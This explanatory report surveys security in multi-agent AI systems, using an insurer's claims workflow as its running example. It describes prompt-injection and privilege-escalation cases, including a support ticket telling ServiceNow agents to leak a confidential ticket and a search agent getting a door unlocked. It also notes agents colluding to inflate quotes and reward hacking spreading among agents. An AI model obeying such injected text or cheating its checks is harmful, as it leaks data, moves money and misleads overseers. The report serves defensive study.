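Two test collections give some idea of how often attacks through MCP succeed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes MCP-SafetyBench, which covers 20 attack types in five domains. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the benchmark's attacks on the host, the application that runs the model, succeeded 81.94% of the time on average across 13 models. Attacks that injected a false identity worked on every model. Adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.22%, which suggests that such instructions are a poor defence. In the other collection, MSB, attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average over 2,000 cases, with a peak of 76.5% for tools that requested information beyond their purpose. The two averages combine different attacks,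 so neither predicts how often a specific attack, such as a poisoned weather tool, would succeed.

### Messages altered between honest agents

An attacker who can reach the messages between two genuine agents may not need a false card. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He et al., 2025) calls this an Agent-in-the-Middle attack. The attacker controls none of the agents but intercepts the messages addressed to one of them. A language model rewrites these messages to suit the conversation and adapts to the victim's responses. The attack worked across several multi-agent frameworks and ways of connecting agents.

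An encrypted connection with proper certificate checks would keep out an attacker who only taps the network, but not one who controls a message queue or gateway between the agents, because these often decrypt messages before forwarding them. A2A defines signatures for agent cards but relies on the connection to protect messages.

Intermediaries also obscure who made a request. Suppose the repair agent passes part of the job to a paint supplier's agent. The supplier can identify the repair firm as its caller, but A2A gives it no verified information about the insurer. If the supplier then asks for access to something, the request goes back up the chain and appears to the insurer to come from the repair firm. This is part of the wider problem of delegated authority. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the whole chain.

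### Instructions slipped into a conversation

A2A agents can exchange many messages before a task ends, which gives a malicious agent repeated chances to manipulate the other. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it called agent session smuggling. A financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. Before delivering the news, the research agent asked a series of apparently harmless questions, and the assistant revealed its chat history and details of its tools. In a second demonstration, the research agent got the assistant to buy shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 presented this as an abuse of trust between agents, not a flaw in A2A. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would succeed.

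In the insurer's case, the repair agent might pause the task and ask which payment limit applies to the policy. The question sounds reasonable and contains no suspicious command, but the repair firm would learn from the answer how much it can charge.

Lotfi and colleagues describe a related weakness that lets an outsider join someone else's conversation. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and a client may start a new task in an existing context by supplying that identifier. The specification doesn't define who owns a context. A second repair firm that had an account with the same agent and knew the identifier for the insurer's context could therefore add messages to it and receive answers based on the insurer's history.

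This finding is open to some dispute. The specification also requires an authorisation check on every request and tells implementers to limit results to what the caller may access. A careful developer could read that as covering contexts, although the specification doesn't require that reading. An attacker would also still have to learn a valid identifier. MCP's advice is clearer. Its July 2026 version has no sessions at the protocol level, so a server that needs to remember something between calls gives out an identifier, and should check the caller's permission each time it receives that identifier. Akamai, a security company, says the new version eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that applications now have to manage this state themselves and may do it badly.

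### Testing A2A and its specification

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on official A2A demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. It paired the attacks with ordinary tasks so that a system could not score well by refusing everything.

| Attack | What the attacker does | When the attack counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Places altered copies of a genuine card in the registry | The system fails to pick the genuine card from a set of 11 |
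| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with functions missing from its card | Performance on ordinary tasks falls significantly |
| Cycle overflow | Gets agents to pass a task round in a circle | The system never returns a final result |
| Half-open flooding | Opens many tasks that wait for input and never supplies it | Waiting tasks exceed a set limit and disrupt the service |
| Request forgery | Sends a file link that points into the victim's private network | The agent opens the link and returns a planted marker |
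| Script injection | Hides a program in a document that the agent returns | The user's browser runs the program |

Several of these attacks succeeded in every trial, and Li and colleagues conclude that A2A systems lack robust safeguards at the protocol level. The spoofing result needs careful interpretation because the test is hard. A system choosing at random would fail ten times out of eleven, and a model has little basis for recognising the original among ten near-copies from text alone. A high failure rate in this test supports using cryptographic checks more than it measures how easily a model is deceived. Demonstration systems also tend to have fewer protections than commercial ones.

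The tests appear to predate version 1.0 of A2A, which requires agents to validate file links against request forgery. In a hybrid deployment, the repair firm might return its quote as a link, which the insurer's agent opens with access to the private network. Without this validation, the link could lead to an internal system that the firm cannot reach itself.

Lotfi and colleagues examined the specification of A2A version 1.0 without attacking any running system. They used language models to turn it into 929 statements, built a map of 37 states and 76 transitions from them, and searched the map for harmful sequences. They assumed that every party obeyed all the rules and switched on every optional safeguard. The search produced 17 candidate flaws. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers then removed a duplicate and four false alarms, which left 11. The search may have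 missed others, because the researchers had no independent list of A2A's flaws to check their results against.

Some of the 11 closely match Li and colleagues' attacks. The specification sets no time limit on a task that is waiting for input, which makes half-open flooding possible, and it has no rule to stop agents from delegating in a circle. Because a practical test and a reading of the rules agree, it is unlikely that the problem was just badly built demonstration systems. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two flaws they considered most severe, the shared contexts and the loss of identity along a chain, to A2A's maintainers. The project's steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

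### What each form of identification proves

The simplest safeguard is the certificate check in an ordinary encrypted connection, which shows that the other end controls a particular web domain. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so the repair firm gets the same kind of evidence about the insurer.

A signed agent card lets the reader detect any change made after signing, but this protection depends on where the reader gets the key to check the signature. A2A allows the signature itself to point to the key's location, so an impostor can sign a false card and direct the insurer to the impostor's own key, which will verify the signature. Lotfi and colleagues want clients to take keys only from sources they already trust. Even then, as Ghumare notes, the insurer has to decide separately whether it wants to give work to the organisation behind the key.

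Certificates and cards identify an organisation or an address, whereas workload identity identifies the running program. The best-known open standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). When a program starts, a service on the same machine checks facts that the operating system or cloud platform can confirm, such as the account the program runs under and the software image it came from. If these match an administrator's entry, the program receives a short-lived certificate containing its name, such as "payment agent, claims department". The program can use this certificate for mutual TLS, so it doesn't need a stored password. Two companies can accept each other's certificates by exchanging the public keys of the services that issue them.

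An authentic agent may still be unsuitable. A registry's operator can vet agents before listing them, and the value of a listing depends on that vetting. However, A2A has no standard registry. Lane (2026) built a directory of agent cards for the website APIs.io and then reported, in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, that public cards are of poor quality.

Decentralised identifiers need no central issuer. The owner of an identifier holds a private key, and anyone can look up the matching public key, for example in a shared ledger. Hashgraph Online's *Patchwork* lists several such schemes for agents, including its own. These schemes can show that today's counterpart holds the same key as last month's. The insurer still needs someone it trusts to confirm that the key belongs to a particular repair firm.

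| Method | What the insurer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate check | The other end controls the firm's domain | Which program is answering |
| Signed card | The card is as the key's holder signed it | Whether the listed skills are real |
| SPIFFE | A registered program is running | Whether hostile text is steering it |
| Registry listing | The registry's operator accepted the agent | Whether the agent has changed since |
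| Decentralised identifier | The counterpart holds a known key | Who the key's holder is, without outside confirmation |

Much of this machinery is meant for agents that have not dealt with each other before. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, distinguishes discovery during a task from discovery through settings fixed in advance. An insurer with a few hundred contracted repair firms can use fixed settings. Its staff can record each firm's address and key when they sign the contract, so the orchestrator never has to choose among unknown cards. The insurer can then no longer find new firms automatically, but this is probably a small loss because it inspects its repairers anyway.

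### A genuine quote with a hostile sentence

Suppose the insurer has done all this. The repair firm's card carries a valid signature from the recorded key, both sides present certificates, and the program at the other end is the one the firm registered. But the day before, someone emailed the firm a hidden instruction, and the firm's agent read it. The quote for the door now includes an extra sentence saying that the firm has changed banks and that the insurer's head office has approved payment to the new account.

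Every identity check correctly passes, because the quote did come from the repair firm's agent and nobody altered it on the way. The checks would also pass if a hacker had taken over the agent and was using its real keys, or if the firm had decided to cheat. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, guidance from an open-source group for the financial industry, gives a similar example inside a single company, in which a compromised fraud-detection agent sends false clearances to the agent that makes payments.

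Authentication still helps here because it lets the insurer set rules for each sender. The insurer can allow an agent with the repair firm's key to submit a quote but not to change bank details. If the payment system takes the account number only from the record that staff made when they signed the contract, the extra sentence has no effect, whoever wrote it. An inflated price is harder to stop because the repair firm's agent is entitled to set the price. To catch it, the insurer has to compare the quote with the cost of similar repairs or send someone to look at the door.

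## How can authority be passed between agents without being abused?

The insurer can decide what each known sender may do, but agents often make requests on someone else's behalf. Delegation means passing on a task together with the authority to carry it out, so the whole chain needs to be checked. Suppose a policyholder wants the insurer to pay for a dent that is older than the policy.

1. The policyholder uploads a claim form and a forged letter, in which an assessor dates the damage to last week and approves 1,800 euros. Policyholders may upload letters.
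2. The intake agent writes "assessor approved 1,800 euros" in its summary. It may summarise anything that arrives.
3. The orchestrator reads the summary and orders the payment. It may do so for approved claims.
4. The payment agent pays the repair firm. It may make any payment the orchestrator orders.

Every handoff was permitted, yet the policyholder has in effect approved their own claim. The payment agent is a confused deputy, because an intake agent that cannot pay anyone has triggered a payment through it. As with the payment instruction in the other driver's letter, each check covered a single handoff, and none tested whether the party that started the chain could authorise the final action. *HDP* (2026), which proposes signed records of human approval, notes that the last agent has no standard way to verify that a person authorised the action, so an injected instruction can pass for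 a delegated one.

### How ServiceNow's agents recruited each other

A commercial product showed the same weakness in November 2025. ServiceNow sells software for running IT support and other internal services, and its Now Assist agents can call on one another. The security firm AppOmni found that an attacker could store an instruction in a support ticket and have it take effect when a more privileged user's agent read the ticket. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection.

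Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it should first copy the text of a confidential ticket into it, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the platform brought in the second, which copied the confidential text into the ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to an outside address.

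Three default settings made this possible. Both language models that customers could select supported discovering other agents. The platform also put all agents in the same channel into one team and marked each newly published agent as discoverable.

In this test, the agents ran with the rights of the user who started the conversation, an administrator, not those of the ticket's author. The access check passed because an administrator may read any ticket. Both agents had the same rights and differed only in their tools, although TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

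ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the AI had no bug, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni advises customers to require a user's confirmation before an agent changes records or sends email, and to put agents with different jobs in separate teams. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow's reply confirms that the behaviour occurs.

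### What counts as privilege escalation

Privilege escalation happens when someone gains rights they should not have. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it for agents. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including all its arguments.

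Because an action's arguments count, T(q) can include a payment to the repair firm's account but not a payment of the same sum to another account. The definition is very strict, since even a harmless extra search would be an escalation. It also can't be used directly as a check, because nobody has a list of T(q) before the agents start work. Finally, it compares actions with the request without considering whether the user was entitled to make it. If a dishonest policyholder asks for a payment, that payment is part of T(q), so the insurer needs a separate rule about what policyholders may request.

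Ji and colleagues go through every kind of input and action in their model of an agent system and arrive at five attack routes.

| Route | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| A malicious user's request | A policyholder types an instruction into the claim form |
| A tool's result | A web search returns a page with planted text |
| Text retrieved from a database | A search of past claims returns a poisoned note |
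| A message from another agent | The repair firm's agent asks for a change of bank account |
| An unverified agent's own tool calls | An add-on agent opens customer files it has no need for |

The fourth route was demonstrated with a home assistant. A user installed a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request and the smart-lock agent opened the door. The attack also worked with a benign search agent that had read an injected instruction on a web page.

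### Rules that the agents cannot change

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a defence that uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that no agent can override. Each tool has five labels, covering what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. Agents and databases have simpler labels. During a run, SEAgent draws a graph with arrows showing how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, a program that doesn't use a language model checks the graph against a list of rules, starting with the most specific. The first matching rule determines whether SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

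One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity, no matter how many agents are in between. In the home example, SEAgent found the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock and refused the call.

In the case of the forged letter, a similar rule would block any path from unfiltered outside content to a sensitive tool that writes or executes. That would stop the false claim, but also honest ones, because they too begin with an upload and end with a payment. The insurer could instead have SEAgent ask an employee for approval. But the prompt includes an option to allow the same pattern permanently, and an employee tired of clicking could use it to approve the same path a later attack would take.

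Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks, and none succeeded. In AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.82% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. In InjecAgent, poisoned database text aimed at causing physical harm worked in 80% of cases without a defence and in up to 54.55% against IsolateGPT. SEAgent's results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The tests covered malicious text injected through tool results and databases, so the only evidence on attacks between agents is the case of the lock.

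SEAgent's effect on performance depends on the set-up. On API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks, it made roughly as many correct tool calls as the undefended agent and blocked only two harmless tasks. When its memory component, which carries information between rounds of conversation, was switched on, correctness on two-tool tasks was 50%, against 74.39% for the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usability, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. One-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83 and used about 35% more tokens.

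In two multi-agent scenarios, SEAgent used 32% and 39% fewer tokens than the undefended system, although users had to send slightly more messages. Because the tools in these scenarios were simulated, Ji and colleagues skipped the labels and enforced no rules, so the saving comes from the memory component. The experiment therefore does not measure how often the rules would block legitimate work among several agents, which is probably the most important drawback for an insurer.

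### Whose permissions should an agent use?

SEAgent checks the path a request has taken, whereas ordinary access control checks the credentials that come with it. Ordinary access control usually uses OAuth, the standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. The first program presents an access token, a piece of data that lists what the program may do and usually works for anyone who holds it.

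The simplest method is to pass the user's full token down the chain. This stops agents from exceeding the user's permissions, but it gives every agent all of them. If a claims handler's token reaches the records agent, that agent can also approve payments, and the log attributes every action to the handler. The ServiceNow case had the same weakness, since an agent that only needed to categorise a ticket ran with all of an administrator's rights.

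The insurer could instead give every agent its own permissions. The log then shows which agent acted, and the records agent no longer has the handler's right to approve payments. But anyone who can persuade an agent can now use that agent's rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a patching agent with broad write access. An insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them.

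OAuth token exchange keeps the identities of both the user and the agent. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how an agent sends the user's token and its own to an authorisation server. The server can return a new token that is valid for one service, carries fewer permissions and expires soon, after a minute in one example. The new token names the user as its subject and the agent as the "actor", the party acting for the user. If that agent delegates further, the next token can list the earlier actors too.

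This record of earlier actors is useful for an audit but doesn't stop an attack. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The payment system could see that a request had come through the intake agent, but under the standard it could not refuse the payment for that reason. An IETF draft proposes six ways to preserve the chain of actors, some of which let a service verify it. Token exchange also requires contacting the server at every handoff. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents.

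### Safe authority as an intersection

An agent acting for someone should be able to do only what every party in the chain of delegation may do. In set notation, if P₀ is the original grant and P₁ to Pₙ are the permissions of the agents that pass the task along, the safe authority at the end is

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

For the insurer, the original grant has to come from the claims department, not the policyholder, who has no right to order payments.

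| Party | Permissions |
|---|---|
| P₀: claims department's grant for this claim | Open this policy; request quotes; pay contracted repairers up to 2,000 euros |
| P₁: orchestrator | Open any policy; request quotes; pay contracted repairers up to 5,000 euros |
| P₂: payment agent | Pay any account up to 10,000 euros; cancel payments |
| P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ | Pay contracted repairers up to 2,000 euros |

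The payment agent's own permissions would let it transfer 1,800 euros to a stranger's account. The intersection of permissions blocks this transfer because neither the claims department's grant nor the orchestrator's permissions include it. A payment of 4,000 euros to a contracted repairer is also blocked because it exceeds the claims department's limit. The payment agent can't cancel a payment either, because it is the only party with permission to do so.

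The rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the platform had counted the ticket's author as part of the chain, because the author had no right to read the confidential ticket. But it can be difficult to decide whose permissions to include. The policyholder and the intake agent only supply information about the claim, and neither has the right to pay claims. If the insurer includes their permissions in the intersection, it can never pay a claim. If it leaves them out, the safe set includes paying 1,800 euros for the old dent, so the intersection limits the fraud to 2,000 euros and a contracted repairer but does not prevent it.

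### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Some tokens contain their own limits, so an agent can delegate narrower authority without contacting a server each time. The IETF draft *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the values it may enter.

1. The claims department's server signs a first token for the orchestrator, with the permissions in P₀ and an expiry time.
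2. The orchestrator creates a second token for the payment agent. It permits only the payment tool, this repair firm's account and a maximum of 1,800 euros. The orchestrator signs it with its own key.
3. The payment agent sends both tokens to the payment system and signs the exact call it wants to make.
4. The payment system checks the first signature with a public key it already has. It then checks that the second token came from the first token's holder, adds no permission and expires no later.

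The second token also contains a fingerprint of the first, so nobody can attach it to a different grant. If an injected instruction tells the payment agent to use another account, the payment system rejects the payment, whatever reason the agent gives. This protection works only if the payment agent has no standing permission to make payments. Otherwise, the attacker can have it use that permission instead.

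Older designs work in a similar way. Macaroons let a holder add conditions to a token, and the service checks those conditions when the holder uses the token. Biscuit adds public-key signatures and a small logic language for the rules. *AIP* (2026) uses Biscuit for chains of agents and a simpler signed token for single MCP calls. It also notes that an earlier Google DeepMind proposal based on macaroons came without an implementation. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, likewise proposes that each handoff pass on a subset of the authority. The security of Niyikiza's design depends on correctly checking whether one set of permissions lies within another. Niyikiza calls this check novel, and its formal verification was still in progress in June 2026.

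### When a permitted action serves the attacker

A permission set doesn't record the purpose of a request, and Yang and colleagues warn that a summary can lose it too. Suppose an honest policyholder asks whether the policy would cover a damaged door, and the intake agent summarises this as "claim for damaged door". The orchestrator obtains a quote and orders a payment of 1,800 euros. Every token is valid and every action lies in the intersection, but the policyholder only asked a question. Narrower tokens would not help, because the mistake occurred before anyone created them.

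An attacker can also stay within the limits, as a repair firm does when it inflates its quote. Niyikiza lists this kind of abuse among the threats the tokens don't address, since they don't control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. A token for payments of up to 1,800 euros would by itself allow several of them, so the payment system has to track payments itself and reject a second one on the same claim.

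### Agentic JWT

In *Agentic JWT*, Goswami (2025) tries to add purpose to the JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. The organisation first registers each agent with its authorisation server, along with a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's prompt, tools and settings. It can also register workflows, which are the steps of a task in their permitted order.

When an agent wants to call an outside service, a software library in the same process recomputes the checksum and requests a token for the current step. The server checks that the agent is unchanged and may carry out this step, then issues a token that lists the workflow, the step and the chain of agents that led to it. The agent needs its own private key to use the token, which makes it harder for another agent in the same program to use that token. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a later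 draft for the IETF, recommends that tokens expire after five minutes and adds approval gates, which are steps that must be complete before later ones can start.

An approval gate could stop the false claim. If the workflow requires an assessor's approval before payment, a sentence in a summary doesn't complete that step. But in the draft, the server gets the list of completed steps from the agent's own request, so the check is only as reliable as the library that compiled the list. Workflow checking is also off by default, and the gate doesn't help if a real assessor approves the claim because of a forged photograph.

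Goswami built a prototype with four agents that repair vulnerable software and reports that it blocked all the attack requests and added less than two milliseconds of delay. Goswami leaves the full results to a later publication, so it is hard to judge how demanding the attacks were. Goswami also concedes that the checksum has difficulty distinguishing an injection from the normal changes to an agent's prompt as the software fills in user input and tool results. The paper proposes a solution, but Goswami has yet to test it across a range of real situations. The organisation must also re-register an agent whenever its prompt, tools or settings change.

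Token exchange is the only token method described here that is an approved internet standard. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that even this standard and related specifications give no consistent way to record who acts for whom. In June 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group took on the topic of agents that act for users, and IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen competing drafts. An insurer that adopts one of these drafts now may have to replace it.

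### Taking authority back

Agents can create other agents while they work, which complicates revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it expires. Suppose the orchestrator has a token valid until 10:30. At 10:00 it creates an agent to compare repair prices and gives that agent its own token. At 10:05 the insurer's staff discover that an attacker is steering the orchestrator and revoke the orchestrator's token.

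Under token exchange, the new agent's token may remain valid. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a single event that creates no tight link between the two tokens, and they let each implementation decide whether revoking the old token also cancels the new one. The new token could also remain valid past 10:30 if the server gave it a later expiry time.

With narrowing tokens, no descendant can outlast its parent, so all authority derived from the orchestrator's token ends by 10:30. But a service that checks tokens offline can't detect the revocation at 10:05, so it could keep accepting the revoked tokens until they expire. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and recommends short lifetimes. A later document might let services reject a revoked token and all its descendants, but the services would then need up-to-date revocation notices and would lose part of the benefit of working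 offline. Five-minute tokens shorten the gap, but a payment takes only seconds and could still go through before the token expires.

The staff also need to know which agents exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents delegate without approval only if each grant has an expiry timer and the system records the chain of grants. They also warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. The insurer's payment system should therefore check the current status of the whole chain immediately before each transfer, even if that requires a network call.

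## Are several agents less secure than one?

Most of these difficulties come from passing authority between agents, so the insurer might ask whether it needs four. A single agent could read the claim, look up the policy, obtain the quote and make the payment. It would need no delegation tokens, and it would read the driver's letter itself rather than rely on a summary. But it would also have access to the payment tool while reading letters from strangers, so one successful prompt injection could make it send money.

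Splitting the work gives attackers more targets, such as the messages between agents, the shared claim file and each agent's credentials. It also copies personal data into more prompts, notes and logs. It can also become unclear which agent is responsible for a check. The payment agent may rely on the orchestrator to have checked the claim, while the orchestrator relies on the intake agent to have done so.

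In return, each agent can have narrower permissions. The insurer can also separate duties, as accountants do when they forbid the person who approves a payment from making it. And a second agent can check the first one's work, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

### Removing the interaction

A failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with the number of agents. As Yang and colleagues propose, researchers can settle this by comparing what happens with and without the interaction between agents. They can remove the interaction by giving all the work to one agent or by cutting the link between two. The failure may then persist, shrink or disappear. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of effect.

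| Effect | Result of removing the interaction | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | A forged letter fools whichever agent reads it |
| Amplified | The failure is still possible, but less likely or less harmful | A false note misleads one agent instead of four |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Two agents hand a task back and forth until the system crashes |
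| Structurally multi-agent | The comparison makes no sense | The agents of two repair firms agree to inflate their quotes |

The last kind needs a different experiment, because one agent can't collude with itself. Researchers have to keep the agents and change the relationship between them, for instance by stopping the two repair firms' agents from exchanging messages.

Few studies make the comparisons needed to tell whether several agents are less secure than one. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 examined effects that a group of agents inherits from single agents or amplifies, but only 6 of the 21 also tested a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works against a group, but not whether the group made it worse. An overlapping set of 36 works examined failures that have no meaningful single-agent version.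 Only 12 of those included a comparison focused on the relation between agents.

The audit found other gaps that make results hard to combine. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events, so their rates may not be comparable. Twenty recorded everything the agents did, but only one of those explicitly reported which events depended on which. Of the 44 works, 42 kept the same agents throughout a run, so they did not test systems that admit unfamiliar agents partway through.

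### Direct comparisons

Two studies from 2026 compared one agent with several on the same tasks. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent designs in a web browser, on a computer desktop and in a programming environment. The attacker in their tests was a malicious user who openly asked for something harmful. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested agents against an outside attacker who controlled only web pages. They kept the model, tools and user's task the same and changed only whether one agent or a team did the work.

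| Test | Model | Attack succeeds against one agent | Attack succeeds against several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful browser tasks, orchestrator with one worker | GPT-4o | 10% | 3–5% |
| Harmful browser tasks, specialists talking directly to each other | GPT-4o | 10% | 7–11% |
| Harmful browser tasks, orchestrator with specialists | GPT-4o | 10% | 27–38% |
| Harmful programming tasks, all designs | GPT-4o | 9.4% | 14.4–42.5% |
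| Fake login page | GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |
| Fake repair advice that leaks login data | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Fake repair advice that leaks login data | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Multi-agent systems usually did worse than single agents. Hagag and colleagues report GPT-4o results for 36 combinations of design and environment. The multi-agent system completed a larger share of harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 combinations, a smaller share in 7 and the same share in 2. Some differences are only a few tasks and could be chance, but a rise from 10 to 38 harmful browser tasks completed out of 100 is too large to be chance.

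Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to the way an orchestrator divides a request. A specialist agent that only clicks or fills in forms receives one small instruction that doesn't reveal the overall goal. Specialists that communicated directly with each other had access to the whole goal and refused far more often. In programming, the most dangerous design was a chain from designer to coder to reviewer to tester. Its planning stage refused only 8.1% of harmful requests, compared with 84.4% for the single agent, probably because a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification once a designer has written it up.

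A company that tested its agents only on harmless tasks would miss this risk. The browser specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the single agent's 93%, but they also completed about three to four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful programming tasks in any design, and at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles.

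In Malla and Siby's fake-login test, the team already had a form of separated duties, with one agent browsing the shop and another holding the saved passwords. But the password agent filled in the user's details when the browsing agent asked, without checking which site would receive them. GPT-5.4 mostly resisted the attack when one agent saw both the page and the password request. The other three models gave away the password in at least 92% of runs, whether alone or in a team. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the team largely inherited the failure with those three models and amplified it with GPT-5.4.

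In Malla and Siby's study, a team was clearly more secure than a single agent in only one case, and this was partly an accident. GPT-5.2 leaked login data less often as a team, but in the logs, agents gave up because they wrongly believed that the team lacked a necessary tool. They never warned the user about an attack, and the same confusion would make them fail at legitimate tasks. A third attack, which is impossible against a single agent, made two agents delegate to each other in a circle until the software crashed. Without added defences, it succeeded in 80% of runs on average across three of the four models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted it.

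Neither study tests the strongest argument for several agents, which is that software outside the models can enforce narrow permissions. Malla and Siby's password agent could send a password to any site. If a fixed program had released each password only to the site it belonged to, the fake page would have received no password. The insurer's rule of paying only registered accounts works the same way.

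### How much do extra reviewers help?

Suppose the insurer has three reviewer agents read every claim. Each misses 10% of attacks, and any one of them can stop a payment. If their failures are independent, one reviewer's miss makes a miss by the next no more likely, and the chance that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

One fraudulent claim in a thousand gets through. But if the reviewers all fail on the same claims, 100 in a thousand get through, just as with a single reviewer. Each reviewer's error rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer can't find out which case it is in by testing each reviewer separately.

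Security also depends on how the reviewers' verdicts are combined. If payment goes ahead when at least two of the three approve, independent reviewers let through 2.8% of attacks, compared with 0.1% when any reviewer can stop a claim. But letting any reviewer stop a claim also blocks more honest claims. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of honest claims and these errors are independent, together they stop about 14%.

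Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases between independence and complete overlap. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10%, the chance that both miss is 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, which is better than the 10% for one reviewer but nearly four times the 1% for two independent reviewers.

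Using models from different developers may lower the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, so replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more alike.

However, the gain from mixing models may be small. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge fixed statements as true or false, and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the share was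 higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Differences in the models' own accuracy mattered more than which family they came from. The study tested factual statements, not attacks. An attacker could reduce the gain further by testing a forged letter on several public models and revising it until all of them accept it.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often selected a shared mistake.

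Changing the models can't help if all the reviewers rely on the same forged letter. The insurer would gain more by giving each reviewer different evidence, such as the original documents, the assessor's own record or past repair prices.

Several agents can be more secure than one when an attacker controls only a minority of them, because the honest agents can outvote the compromised ones. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems that give the same sub-task to a group of agents and combine their answers. Attacks in which malicious agents tuned their answers succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers. Wang and colleagues' proposed replacement, SecMAS, picks the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large set of the others, and it resisted all the attacks they tried. But SecMAS relies on honest agents giving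 similar answers, so it would also select a falsehood that most of them had taken from the same document.

### Cheating without an attacker

Agents can also cause each other to misbehave when nobody is attacking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which agents cheat on a task to pass an automated check. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

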